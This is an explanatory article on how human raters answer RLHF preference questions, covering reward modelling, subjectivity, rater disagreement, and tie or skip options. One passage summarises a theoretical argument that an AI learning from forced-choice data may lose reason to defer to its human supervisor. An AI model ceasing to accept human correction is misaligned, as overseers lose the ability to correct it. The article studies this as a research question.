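# How annotators answer preference questions about subjective qualities

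## How a preference question becomes a training signal

Developers first train language models such as ChatGPT and Claude to predict text from very large collections of writing, then train them further to be usable assistants. In part of that further training, a developer shows people two responses to the same request, asks which they think is more helpful, less harmful, or simply better, and uses many thousands of their answers to adjust the model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The person who judges is a rater (also called an annotator or labeler), and a prompt with its two candidate responses is a preference pair.

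Developers ask for opinions because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a second reason, which is that it is far easier for both people and models to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

### From a prompt to a stored label

MultiPref is a public dataset of about 10,000 preference pairs, with prompts mostly from real users. One of those users asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is a better gift. One response is 356 words long and goes through a numbered list of factors, starting with style. The other is 53 words long and says the choice ultimately depends on personal preference.

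Four raters from a pool of 189 workers on the crowdsourcing site Prolific judged each pair of responses in MultiPref. Each rater either called a tie or picked one response and marked it as slightly or significantly better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the necklace pair to illustrate disagreement about verbosity, so the pair's four raters did not all favour the same response.

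MultiPref allows five answers to each pair of responses, but most training keeps only two. In Anthropic's early work on Claude, raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that the developers reduced each mark to a binary signal before training on it. Each training example then consists of a prompt, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one. If a rater thought the short necklace answer was slightly better, the short answer becomes the chosen response and the long one the rejected response, and the data no longer shows that the preference was slight. "Chosen" means only that the rater thought the response was better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

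### From labels to a score

The next step is to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs the score. Raters supplied only choices, so the developer needs a rule that relates scores to choices.

The usual rule dates from 1952 and carries the names of its authors, Bradley and Terry. It starts from the assumption that each item has some hidden positive strength p, and that the chance of a judge choosing A over B is A's share of the total, p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, gives the form that reward models use:

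P(A chosen over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose a reward model gives the short necklace answer a score of 2 and the long one a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a rater will choose the short answer is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73 per cent. A difference of 2 would give about 88 per cent, and a difference of 0 would give 50 per cent.

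The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73 per cent as scores of 2 and 1. A score of 2 on its own therefore doesn't show whether a response is good, because two excellent responses can differ by the same amount as two dreadful ones.

To fit the scores, the developer minimises a loss, a measure of how badly the model's predictions match the stored choices. The basic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the rater chose. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the short answer and 1.31 if the rater chose the long one. No finite gap brings the loss to zero, so every stored choice pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the other. The size of the push depends on the current gap between the scores, not on how sure the rater was, which nobody stored.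 Opposite labels push in opposite directions. If three raters choose the short answer and one chooses the long, the pushes cancel when the short answer's score is about 1.10 higher, which gives it a predicted probability of 75 per cent.

In the last step the language model writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, the standard early example, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for this final stage. No rater reads the responses at this point. The reward model stands in for the raters, and whatever it picked up from their labels, including any arbitrary choices among them, now shapes the assistant. (A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward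 model. It needs the same labels.)

### Where human labels remain in use

Much of the newer training doesn't rely on opinions. When a task has a checkable result, a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known one or run tests on a piece of code, and the outcome serves as the reward. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 largely this way, though it also used reward models for general preferences in the final stage to refine the model. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that developers use preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which poem is better, which explanation is clearer, or which tone is kinder.

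A language model can also do the rating. According to Lambert's 2026 figures, a single human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a strong language model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while model labels have little noise but more systematic bias. Developers also use language models to grade responses against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the particular prompt. This extends automatic rewards to tasks without a checkable answer.

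People still label preference data, however. Academic studies find that preference labels from models work about as well as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage and do not disclose their mix of human and model labels. Some research suggests dividing the work, with people labelling the difficult pairs and models the rest. New public datasets of human preferences also continue to appear. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference*, for example, contains more than 40,000 human-annotated samples spanning science, coding and several languages. People's votes between pairs of responses also remain a common way to compare finished models. Arena, the best-known site for such votes, reached annualised revenue of about 100 million dollars in 2026 from selling this kind of evaluation.

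When a model replaces the human annotator, it still has to choose which necklace answer is "more helpful".

### Subjective predicates

Words like "helpful" belong to a class that linguists have studied mainly using examples about food. In *Two Kinds of Subjectivity*, Kennedy (2012) imagines two diners, Anna and Beatrice, who disagree about whether a dish of Roman tripe is tasty. They contradict each other, yet neither seems to have made a mistake. If they disagree about whether the tripe is vegetarian, one of them is wrong, because tripe is a cow's stomach. Whether people can disagree without error is the usual test for a subjective predicate, a word whose application depends partly on the standards or tastes of the person applying it.

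Preference questions are comparative, which removes one source of subjectivity. Two people can disagree about whether someone is tall without either being mistaken, because they can draw the line for tallness in different places. But a tape measure can settle which of two people is taller. "Tastier than" remains subjective, since Anna can prefer the tripe and Beatrice the haggis without either being wrong. Kennedy concludes that subjectivity has two sources, vague cut-off points and qualitative evaluation, and that only the second carries over into comparisons.

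"Helpful" seems to behave like "tasty", though it is not one of his examples. Saying that a rater finds the short necklace answer more helpful sounds natural, while saying that she finds it 303 words shorter sounds odd. If so, asking which response is more helpful, rather than whether a response is helpful, spares raters from having to agree on a cut-off but doesn't remove their differences of taste. "Helpful" may well have a factual side too, as "longer" does. The flight from Chicago to Hong Kong takes over two and a half hours more than the one to Tokyo, yet two passengers can disagree about which felt longer without either being wrong.

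### Four ways for the answer to be missing

A subjective question can have a good answer for each person. But sometimes "which is more X?" has no answer even for one rater using her own standards, for at least four reasons.

In the simplest case, the two responses have the same amount of X. Lambert reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT offered him two completions so similar in content that there was little reason to prefer either. Bradley-Terry scores represent this case well, as a difference of zero.

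Some raters have no opinion about which response is better, which is different from judging the two equal. In a lecture, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude and one by ChatGPT, and asks which is better. Someone who never reads verse may have no opinion, while a poet sees a clear winner. Survey researchers call the answer that someone with no opinion gives when pressed a non-attitude.

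Incomparability is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinetist. Neither career seems better, but they do not seem equally good either. If they were equal, a slightly improved legal career, such as one with a little more pay, would be better than the musical one, and it does not seem to be.

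The necklace answers might be like this. The long one covers more ground, the short one takes less time to read, and it is not obvious how to weigh one advantage against the other. Suppose a rater cannot choose between them, and the long answer then gains a mildly useful sentence about skin allergies. If the two had been equally good, she should now prefer the long one. If she still cannot choose, they were probably not tied, though she may instead have missed the improvement or be unsure of her own opinion, and it is hard for an observer to tell these explanations apart. Philosophers dispute whether such cases are true incomparability or only indeterminacy about which option is better.

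A single score cannot represent this kind of incomparability. Any two scores are either equal or one is larger, and if r_A equals r_B, any increase in r_A puts A ahead. Lambert names the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem as the usual justification for fitting a single reward. One of its axioms, completeness, also rules out incomparability, because it requires that a person given any two options either prefers one or is indifferent. Lambert thinks essentially none of the theorem's axioms hold for preference data.

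Finally, the question may presuppose something false. If raters are asked which of the two necklace answers is more harmful, they have no correct choice, because neither is harmful. A plain "tie" would not distinguish this case from two equally dangerous responses, and the difference matters to a developer using a safety dataset, even if it may be logically right to call two harmless answers equal. Raters may also treat the two cases differently. A rater who has to name the more harmful necklace answer may pick the one she likes less, for its length or vagueness, and her dislike is then recorded as a judgment of harm.

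In a forced choice, the rater must pick A or B, so all four cases produce the same kind of record, with one response chosen and one rejected. Someone reading that record cannot tell these cases from a firm, well-founded preference.

### Disagreement and inconsistency

Suppose three-quarters of all answers to the necklace question favour the short response. Three raters in four may like brevity while the fourth likes thoroughness, and all of them would choose the same way next month. This is disagreement, in which different raters give different answers to the same item. Alternatively, every rater could pick the short response on three occasions out of four. This is inconsistency, in which one rater gives different answers at different times. The best-fitting score gap is 1.10 in both cases. Asking each rater again and averaging the answers would reduce the effect of inconsistency but would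 not resolve disagreement.

The two need separate measurements. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), a study in which people identified techniques of social influence in texts, reports both: agreement across all the annotators, and agreement between each annotator's earlier and later labels for the same texts. (The statistics for this, such as kappa, correct for agreement by chance.)

An annotator can be highly consistent and still disagree with other annotators. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single annotator corrected grammatical analyses of medieval Latin documents, whose stock phrases recurred weeks or months later. With no record of the earlier decisions, the annotator assigned the same part of speech 99.3 per cent of the time and attached words to the same place in the sentence every time. According to the paper, this shows that the annotator applied the scheme stably,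 but a second annotator might still have applied it differently. Annotators are unlikely to be as consistent on preference questions, because repeated formulas are the easiest material to annotate consistently and Latin grammar leaves less to taste than "helpful" does.

Preference datasets often have several raters for each pair but only one answer from each rater. Zhang and colleagues read the pairs by hand and concluded that most of the disagreements they studied reflect individual tastes rather than raters' errors. That is easy to believe for the necklace pair, because the two responses differ so much in length. But one answer from each of four people cannot show whether any of them would have chosen the same response a week later.

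## What the words helpful, harmful and better leave to the rater

When Anthropic collected its early preference data, it left the key words in its questions almost undefined. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how raters chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn. In one version of the task, raters asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and chose the more harmful response. The first batch of data contained about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 from red-teaming.

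The researchers "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit", because they wanted to test training methods rather than define the words. They also thought human feedback was most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. They chose raters for the quality of their writing, without checking whether their judgments matched anyone else's, and agreement between raters and researchers was only about 63 per cent.

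In its longer instructions, Anthropic told raters that a user in a difficult personal situation might need empathy, while a user with a practical request wants a concise response. In one worked example, about introducing a new dog to the family cat, Anthropic praised a reply that suggested introducing the animals slowly. It marked down a reply that asked for a more detailed description of the pets, because the assistant didn't need one.

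This rules out some bad answers but doesn't decide between the two necklace answers. The question is practical, which favours the short answer. But Anthropic also wanted the assistant to help as a friend or subject expert would, and a jeweller might well go through the factors one by one. Raters also didn't always follow their guidance. Anthropic warned them about invented websites, yet they often preferred responses with links that didn't work.

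"Harmful" was just as open to interpretation. In a message to its regular raters, Anthropic suggested treating factual errors as harmful when a user needs important information. The same wrong answer could therefore count as unhelpful in one task and harmful in the other.

Asking for the more harmful response also affected how the conversation continued, because the response that the rater chose became the next step. Red-teaming conversations therefore tended to get worse as they went on, while helpfulness conversations tended to improve. A developer can in principle swap the labels afterwards to turn "A is more harmful" into "B is less harmful", but the conversation has already continued from A. Raters could explore how badly the model might behave, but they probably produced fewer examples of a dangerous conversation handled well. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train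 a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they recommend asking for the better response instead.

Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. When Anthropic trained reward models mainly on one of these qualities, the models did much worse than chance at judging the other. A rater asked which response is better overall must decide how much risk to accept for more help, because the word "better" doesn't specify how to weigh the two.

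### Asking for an opinion or asking for a ruling

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that people who build datasets on subjective matters should choose between two designs. In a descriptive design, the researcher asks for each rater's own view, as in a survey. In a prescriptive design, the researcher writes down a standard and asks raters to apply it, even if they disagree with it.

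They tested the difference on hate speech. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition. Kappa in the table is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 when they agree completely.

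| What the group had to do | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give a personal view | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |

The control group's result matters most for preference data. Its members were given an official-sounding question and a definition, yet they agreed with each other no more than people who gave their personal views, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. The control group probably relied on their own opinions. If so, telling raters to judge "harmfulness" and adding a sentence of definition may change their answers very little. However, the experiment used single posts with yes-or-no labels, and detailed guidelines for "helpful" would be harder to write.

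The two designs suit different uses. Researchers can use descriptive data to study how opinion varies between groups, find which items people dispute, or estimate how acceptable a model's output would be to its users. They can also train a model on soft labels, such as the share of raters who chose each answer. They can't easily use the data to train a model to follow one policy, and taking a majority vote discards the differences they set out to collect. Surveying opinion properly also takes many raters. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite used 641 annotators for 15 examples.

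Prescriptive data suits a company that wants a model to apply its rules consistently, for example in content moderation. Outsiders can read the guidelines and object to them. Disagreement between raters points to a mistake or to a gap in the guidelines, so agreement is a rough measure of quality, whereas in a descriptive dataset disagreement may be what the researcher wants to study. But prescriptive data can't show what raters themselves believe, because the researcher told them to set their beliefs aside.

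Röttger and colleagues warn against datasets that represent neither a clear range of opinion nor a single standard. Anthropic's 2022 data looks like a mixture of the two. Raters mostly followed their own intuitions, as in a descriptive design, but the reward model then gave every response one score, as if the raters had applied one standard. The raters were not a broad sample either, since at one stage roughly 20 workers had produced about 80 per cent of the data.

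Some newer studies specify more clearly what annotators should judge. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, is descriptive. Participants chose the answer they "would prefer to receive", and the instructions avoided any suggestion that a more personalised answer was better. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators compared responses to coding requests on behalf of a described persona. The researchers told them to judge by which response served the persona better, not by correctness. The annotators knew whose needs counted, but they still had to imagine what such a person would like.

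### One word, several meanings

Even a descriptive question can fail if raters understand it differently. In *Position*, a paper on whether preference data measures preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) use "helpful" as their example. One annotator may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable.

Suppose a user writes that she has just failed her driving test. Response A explains how to book another test and what to practise. Response B consoles her and says that many people fail the first time. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative chooses A, and one who takes it to mean supportive chooses B. Both raters may be sure of their answers and give the same ones a month later.

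Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental traits, use the term measurement non-invariance when the same question measures different things in different people. Asking the same rater again can't reveal the problem, because she will keep reading a word such as "helpful" in her own way. When raters disagree, a developer might personalise the assistant if they want different things from it, but should fix the question if they only read it differently.

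Anna and Beatrice's dispute about the tripe is instead what philosophers of language call faultless disagreement. Max Kölbel defined this in 2004 as a case where one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. If "tasty" just means "tasty to me", neither is wrong, but they no longer contradict each other, because each is talking only about herself. Peter Lasersohn proposed in 2005 that "the tripe is tasty" has the same content whoever says it, but that its truth depends on whose tastes one judges it by. Kölbel also makes truth relative to a perspective, and on his view a person is at fault only if she believes something that is false from her own perspective. Critics reply that if Anna accepts that Beatrice's belief is true by Beatrice's standards, it's hard to see what they still disagree about.

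On this account, the two people must be judging the same proposition, but the two raters of the driving-test responses may not be. If both would say that A is more informative and B is more comforting, they agree about the responses and may have taken "more helpful" as two different questions. Or they might understand the word in the same way but weigh information and comfort differently, which is closer to Anna and Beatrice. A single vote for A or B doesn't show which explanation is right.

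Ghafouri and colleagues name several methods that can help show whether raters understand a word the same way. Analysis of differential item functioning, which researchers use on tests and surveys, compares people from different groups who have the same overall level of the trait being measured. If they still answer an item differently, the item probably works differently across the groups. Factor analysis shows which answers tend to go together. If "helpful" goes with "informative" in one group and with "comforting" in another, the groups are probably not judging the same quality. Researchers can also ask raters in interviews what they took the word to mean.

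The two statistical methods need several questions about each quality and a record of who gave each answer, so they can't be used on a dataset where each rater only casts one vote per pair. The "helpful" example is only an illustration. The experiments in *Position* measure how inconsistent individual raters are, so they don't show how often people read "helpful" in different ways.

### Splitting the question

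One remedy is to ask about each quality separately, as *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) did for helpfulness and safety. In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other gives a complete and well-organised answer. The raters should call the second more helpful and the first more harmless. With a single question, each rater would have to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness.

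Raters agreed more often when they answered separate questions about helpfulness (69.00 per cent) and safety (66.53 per cent) than when they gave one combined preference (61.65 per cent). In spot checks, their answers matched the researchers' own at least 90 per cent of the time with separate questions, compared with less than 80 per cent with the combined one.

These modest gains took work. In early consultations, Dai and colleagues found that raters could have trouble with the "artificially decoupled" qualities, which is understandable because people don't ordinarily call good advice on becoming a serial killer "helpful". The researchers wrote one guide on categories of harm and another on telling the two rankings apart. They also screened about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched the research team's answer keys at least 90 per cent of the time. Some of the agreement therefore reflects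 the researchers' standard, as it should in a prescriptive design.

The separate figures may also make overall agreement look higher than it is. If agreement on one question were independent of agreement on the other, two raters would agree on both only about 46 per cent of the time (0.69 × 0.6653). Splitting the question also doesn't remove the conflict between helpfulness and safety. Dai and colleagues trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then trained the assistant to be as helpful as possible while keeping average harm below a limit. The developer sets that limit, and so makes the trade-off that the raters used to make.

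In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind wrote 23 short rules for Sparrow, an assistant for answering factual questions. One rule was "Do not offer financial advice". A rater saw one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then said whether it had, without comparing responses. In a separate task, raters picked the best response, so "best" still had to cover everything that the rules left out.

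To find out whether specific rules help, the researchers had two people rate each of 1,078 conversations against every specific rule and against a general rule forbidding statements that could be considered harmful. They then combined the specific ratings into a single judgement of whether the model had broken any of the specific harm rules. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, was 0.53 for this combined judgement and 0.37 for the general rule. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 0.47 to 0.59 and 0.29 to 0.46, don't overlap.

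But the list of rules was incomplete. Raters tried to provoke harm in general in 566 conversations, and in at least 19 of these they found harms that no specific rule covered, all involving misinformation or hazardous information. DeepMind would have missed these harms if it had asked only about its own rules. The general question also left gaps, because raters trying to provoke harm in general seldom thought of financial advice, although the instructions listed it as an example.

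Asking about qualities separately doesn't always produce independent answers. For *SurveyLens* (2026), experts compared automatically generated literature surveys on outline, content and references. Their preference on content matched their preference on outline 69.4 per cent of the time, but matched their preference on references only 55.6 per cent of the time. *SurveyLens* attributes this to raters partly judging content from the headings. That is plausible, though a well-organised survey may also have better content.

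### Written principles and overall judgments

A developer can also keep a broad question and give raters written principles for answering it. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examines how much freedom this leaves the raters. Sometimes the principles agree. For a user in an emergency, they favour a response that gives the number 911 over one that only says to call the emergency number. Sometimes they conflict, as when "take an aspirin" is the more helpful answer but "see a doctor" better follows a principle about referring people to experts. And sometimes no principle favours either response, so the principles can't explain the rater's choice.

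*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), which discusses these findings, reports that much alignment data consists of cases of conflict or indifference. Annotators also disagree in some cases where the principles all favour the same response. Deciding which response a principle favours takes judgement, and annotators may reasonably differ from the researchers about it. The paper would instead attribute the disagreement to annotators misreading or ignoring the principles.

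Listing criteria for an overall judgment also leaves raters to decide how much each one counts. *RAGing Against Misogyny* (2026) had two members of its research team rate explanations of implicit misogyny. When they judged whether an explanation was faithful, kappa ranged from 0.505 to 0.710 in Italian and from 0.421 to 0.504 in English. When they chose the better explanation overall, kappa was 0.286 in Italian and 0.333 in English. Their guidelines for the overall choice listed correctness, clarity, usefulness and the avoidance of invented claims, but gave no weights. Two raters provide only weak evidence, but the pattern resembles the one in Safe RLHF.

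Separate criteria can still account for most overall choices. In *SpeechCritic* (2026), raters compared speech samples on five qualities and then overall. An equally weighted sum of the five answers predicted the majority's overall choice about as well as a more flexible model, which was right 92.1 per cent of the time. On a set of English–Spanish comparisons, where raters agreed less, the same sum was right 82.6 per cent of the time. The researchers excluded pairs without a majority for either side, which are the hardest to predict, and they note that their result doesn't show that the list of five qualities is complete.

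### Does higher agreement mean better measurement?

A narrower question improves the measurement only if the narrow quality is what the developer wants to know about, or if the answers to several narrow questions together cover it. If a developer asked which response was longer, for example, raters would agree almost perfectly, but the developer would learn very little about helpfulness.

Narrower questions don't reliably raise agreement. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) showed annotators pairs of messages or other actions by AI agents that had access to private information. The annotators said whether each response leaked sensitive details, whether it left out relevant ones, and which response they preferred overall. They agreed 78.1 per cent of the time on the overall preference, 78.4 per cent on leaks and 75.8 per cent on omissions. However, the researchers had kept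 only pairs in which most of their AI judges favoured the same response, which probably made the overall question easier than usual.

Kappa, however, was 0.606 for the overall preference, 0.558 for leaks and only 0.120 for omissions. The omissions figure is low largely because annotators reported omissions in only 16.5 per cent of responses. Two people answering at random at that rate would already agree about 72 per cent of the time. Annotators also couldn't see the agent's full records, so they noticed an omission mostly when the other response included the missing detail.

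Results for AI raters are also mixed. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared overall scores with scores on separate criteria. It measured agreement with human raters using Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters order the same items. On one set of student essays, GPT-4o's agreement was 0.437 for the overall score and between 0.362 and 0.497 for the separate criteria. For a Llama model, agreement was higher for the overall score (0.576) than for any separate criterion (0.491 to 0.559).

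A stronger test needs a standard of quality that doesn't come from the raters. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) created one by instructing a Claude model to write legal documents at three levels of quality. They gave 30 tasks to 51 lawyers. On some tasks the lawyers scored the documents against a detailed rubric written by legal experts, and on others they said which of two documents they preferred. The preferences matched the intended order 66.9 per cent of the time and the rubric scores 54.2 per cent, where chance would give 50. Preferences also took less time, with a median of 1.9 minutes each against 4.7 for a rubric score.

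Here the broad question did better than the list of narrow ones, perhaps because lawyers recognise qualities that are hard to write into a rubric, or because this rubric didn't match the differences between the documents well. The better documents also tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues had lawyers return to judge 300 pairs in which the lengths were reversed, and estimated that about two-thirds of the preferences' advantage over chance was associated with length. They don't conclude that the lawyers were merely rewarding length, because a longer legal document may be better if it covers more exceptions.

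## Which answers the rater may give

Besides wording the question, a developer decides which answers raters can give. A rater may be unable to say which of two answers about a necklace is more helpful. If the screen offers only A and B, the data will show a vote for one of them. If it also offers a tie, she may choose that, and if she can skip the pair, she may give no judgment.

The table compares seven formats and covers the four cases in which the question has no answer: the responses are equal, the rater has no opinion, the responses cannot be compared, or the question assumes something false (for example, that at least one response is harmful).

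| Format | What the rater can express | What ends up under the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | None of the four cases | All four, along with firm preferences |
| Forced choice plus strength | That her preference is weak or doubtful | All four, along with weak preferences |
| A, B or tie | Equality | Any of the other three cases may become a tie |
| Tie and both-bad | Equality; that neither response is acceptable | No opinion and incomparability; any preference between two bad responses |
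| Tie and "cannot judge" | Equality; that she has no answer | No opinion, incomparability and a false presupposition |
| Separate scores | Equality, to the nearest point; that both responses lack the quality | No opinion and incomparability, behind whatever scores she gives |
| Response set | That either choice would be reasonable | Equality and incomparability, and often no opinion |

### Forced choice

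Forced choice gives the developer a usable label from every judgment and prevents a hurried rater from calling everything a tie. When Meta trained its open chat models, it had raters write a prompt and then choose between two responses from different variants of the model. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, explain that Meta preferred this method to other schemes mainly because it allowed a wider variety of prompts.

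Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that forcing a choice is a flaw in alignment data. They analyse an idealised machine that tries to do what a person wants but must learn this from her choices. If the person is fully rational, the machine always has reason to let her overrule it. If she is not fully rational, it may lack that reason, and it will stay under her supervision only if it tracks its uncertainty about what she wants.

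A rater who finds two answers incomparable but has to pick one may pick at random, and if she sees the same pair again, she may pick the other. A machine that assumes she always has a preference will treat the reversal as a sign that she is unreliable, even though she has made no mistake, and will have less reason to defer to her.

The argument is mathematical, so how much it matters in practice depends on whether people reverse themselves in such cases. Benavoli and colleagues also overstate their case when they write that annotators always have to choose, since MultiPref, for example, lets raters mark a tie. But allowing ties wouldn't fully answer their objection, because a machine that treats a tie as "equally good" would still misrepresent the rater's view.

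### Strength scales

Meta's raters also said how strongly they preferred the response they had chosen. The four levels were "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better / unsure".

The lowest level covers both a weak preference and no preference. A rater who thinks the short necklace answer is slightly better should choose this level, and so should a rater who cannot weigh brevity against coverage. Someone comparing two pieces of code in a language she doesn't know might also choose it, even if one piece is much better. All three have already chosen A or B, so the data records a preferred answer for each.

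Touvron and colleagues tested how well their reward models predicted raters' choices at each level. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Level the rater chose | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

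At the lowest level, the models could barely predict which response the rater had picked. Raters could have been picking arbitrarily, or they could have had real preferences that rested on small details and differed from rater to rater. The explanation that Touvron and colleagues give is closer to the second. If "negligibly better" and "unsure" had been separate answers, Meta could have compared those two groups of ratings.

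Other scales have a midpoint. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants could say that A or B was "much better" or "slightly better", or that the two were "about the same". Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same response in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. The "slightly better" judgments were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on pairs that participants had marked "much better". So some people with hardly any preference still choose a side, even when they can answer "about the same".

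### Ties and the small-improvement test

A tie option lets raters say that two responses are equal. Whether they mean that when they click it is harder to know.

A rater may instead find the responses incomparable, in which case economists would call her preferences incomplete. Adding a sentence about skin allergies to the long necklace answer was an informal version of the small-improvement test, which can tell the two cases apart. To run the test properly, a researcher would also check that the rater prefers the improved answer to the original, in case she overlooked the improvement.

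Robert Aumann proposed a model in 1962 that shows how a rater with incomplete preferences can be coherent. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) describes the model as giving a person several utility functions instead of one. The person ranks one option above another only when every function gives it a higher value.

Suppose the rater scores the necklace answers in two ways, depending on whether she gives more weight to thoroughness or to her own time:

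| Response | More weight on thoroughness | More weight on time |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 5 | 6 |
| Long answer | 7 | 4 |
| Long answer, slightly improved | 7.5 | 4.5 |

The improved long answer beats the original on both scores, so she prefers it. But it beats the short answer on only one score, so she still can't rank those two.

A sceptic could reply that people are just imprecise. A rater may notice the extra sentence when she compares the two long answers, but overlook it when she compares one of them with a very different short answer. On this view, the responses are roughly equal, and she can't judge their value precisely enough to detect a small change.

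Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, ran an experiment that works like a small-improvement test and also addresses this objection. Participants chose between two urns, each containing 100 red and black balls, and won 15 euros if a ball of their chosen colour came out. They knew the mix in Urn A but not in Urn B. Over 21 questions, Urn A went from all red to all black in steps of five balls, while Urn B stayed the same. In each question, participants could choose an urn or click "I am indifferent between the two urns", which left the choice to a fair random device.

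Someone who thinks Urn B is exactly as good as a 50 per cent chance of winning should prefer Urn A when it offers 55 per cent and Urn B when Urn A offers 45 per cent. Under standard theories, she should therefore click "indifferent" at most once. About half of the participants clicked it more than once.

Cettolin and Riedl then replaced Urn B with a sure payment, and hardly anyone clicked "indifferent" more than once. If people had been too imprecise to care about a step of five balls, they should have clicked it repeatedly here too.

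Some participants may have liked leaving the decision to chance. To check this, Cettolin and Riedl (*Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, 2019) designed a further task for people who showed the unusual pattern. About half of them behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third behaved as if they liked to randomise, and the behaviour of the rest fitted both explanations.

The option in these experiments mentioned only indifference, but many people used it for choices where they could not always have been indifferent. Raters may well use a tie button in the same way. If so, a developer who treats every tie as two equal scores will misread some ties. But the participants had no other way to decline to choose, so the experiments don't show what they would have done with a separate option for declining.

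### "Cannot judge"

An option such as "cannot judge" lets the rater skip a pair. It suits a rater who does not know enough to form an opinion. But a rater may also skip because she finds the responses incomparable, or because she was asked which is more harmful and neither is harmful. The developer cannot tell these cases apart without asking for a reason.

Nielsen and Rigotti let people either say they were indifferent or skip the question. More than 1,300 people took part online, across several versions of the experiment. They compared gambles whose payoff depended on whether an online dictionary's word of the day on a future date was a verb. One gamble paid 2 dollars if it was a verb and 14 dollars if it wasn't.

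The payment rule gave participants a reason to skip honestly. The researchers used each person's answers to estimate her preferences, predicted what she would choose on a question she hadn't seen, and paid her according to that prediction. They left skipped questions out of the estimate, so skipping meant roughly "don't use this question to work out what I want", which an undecided rater might also want to tell a developer.

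In the main version, 39 per cent of participants skipped at least once, but they skipped only about 3 per cent of comparisons. They tended to skip when the gambles were very different, and they spent the longest on the questions they skipped. Nielsen and Rigotti also found that skipping and indifference followed distinct patterns.

People seem to have skipped mostly because they didn't know how much risk they wanted to take, rather than because they didn't know how likely a verb was. When the researchers told participants the exact probability, as many people skipped as before. And 36 per cent of those who were certain of their estimate skipped at least once, not much less than the 43 per cent among those who were unsure. A rater who doesn't know how to weigh coverage against reading time is in a similar position to someone who doesn't know how much risk to take.

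When the same people answered the questions without the options to skip or declare indifference, they violated transitivity far more often, for example by choosing A over B, B over C and then C over A. About a third of these violations involved comparisons where people were indifferent or had no preference. Ninety-five per cent of participants also contradicted at least one firm preference they had stated when they were free to skip.

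These reversals were most common on the questions that other participants were most likely to skip. That supports Benavoli and colleagues' prediction that people who have to choose between options they can't rank will sometimes reverse themselves. But people in this study reversed choices they had been free to skip, which suggests that a skip option identifies only some of the options people can't rank. Some of those reversals may be ordinary mistakes, but Nielsen and Rigotti think people are partly unaware of the gaps in their own preferences.

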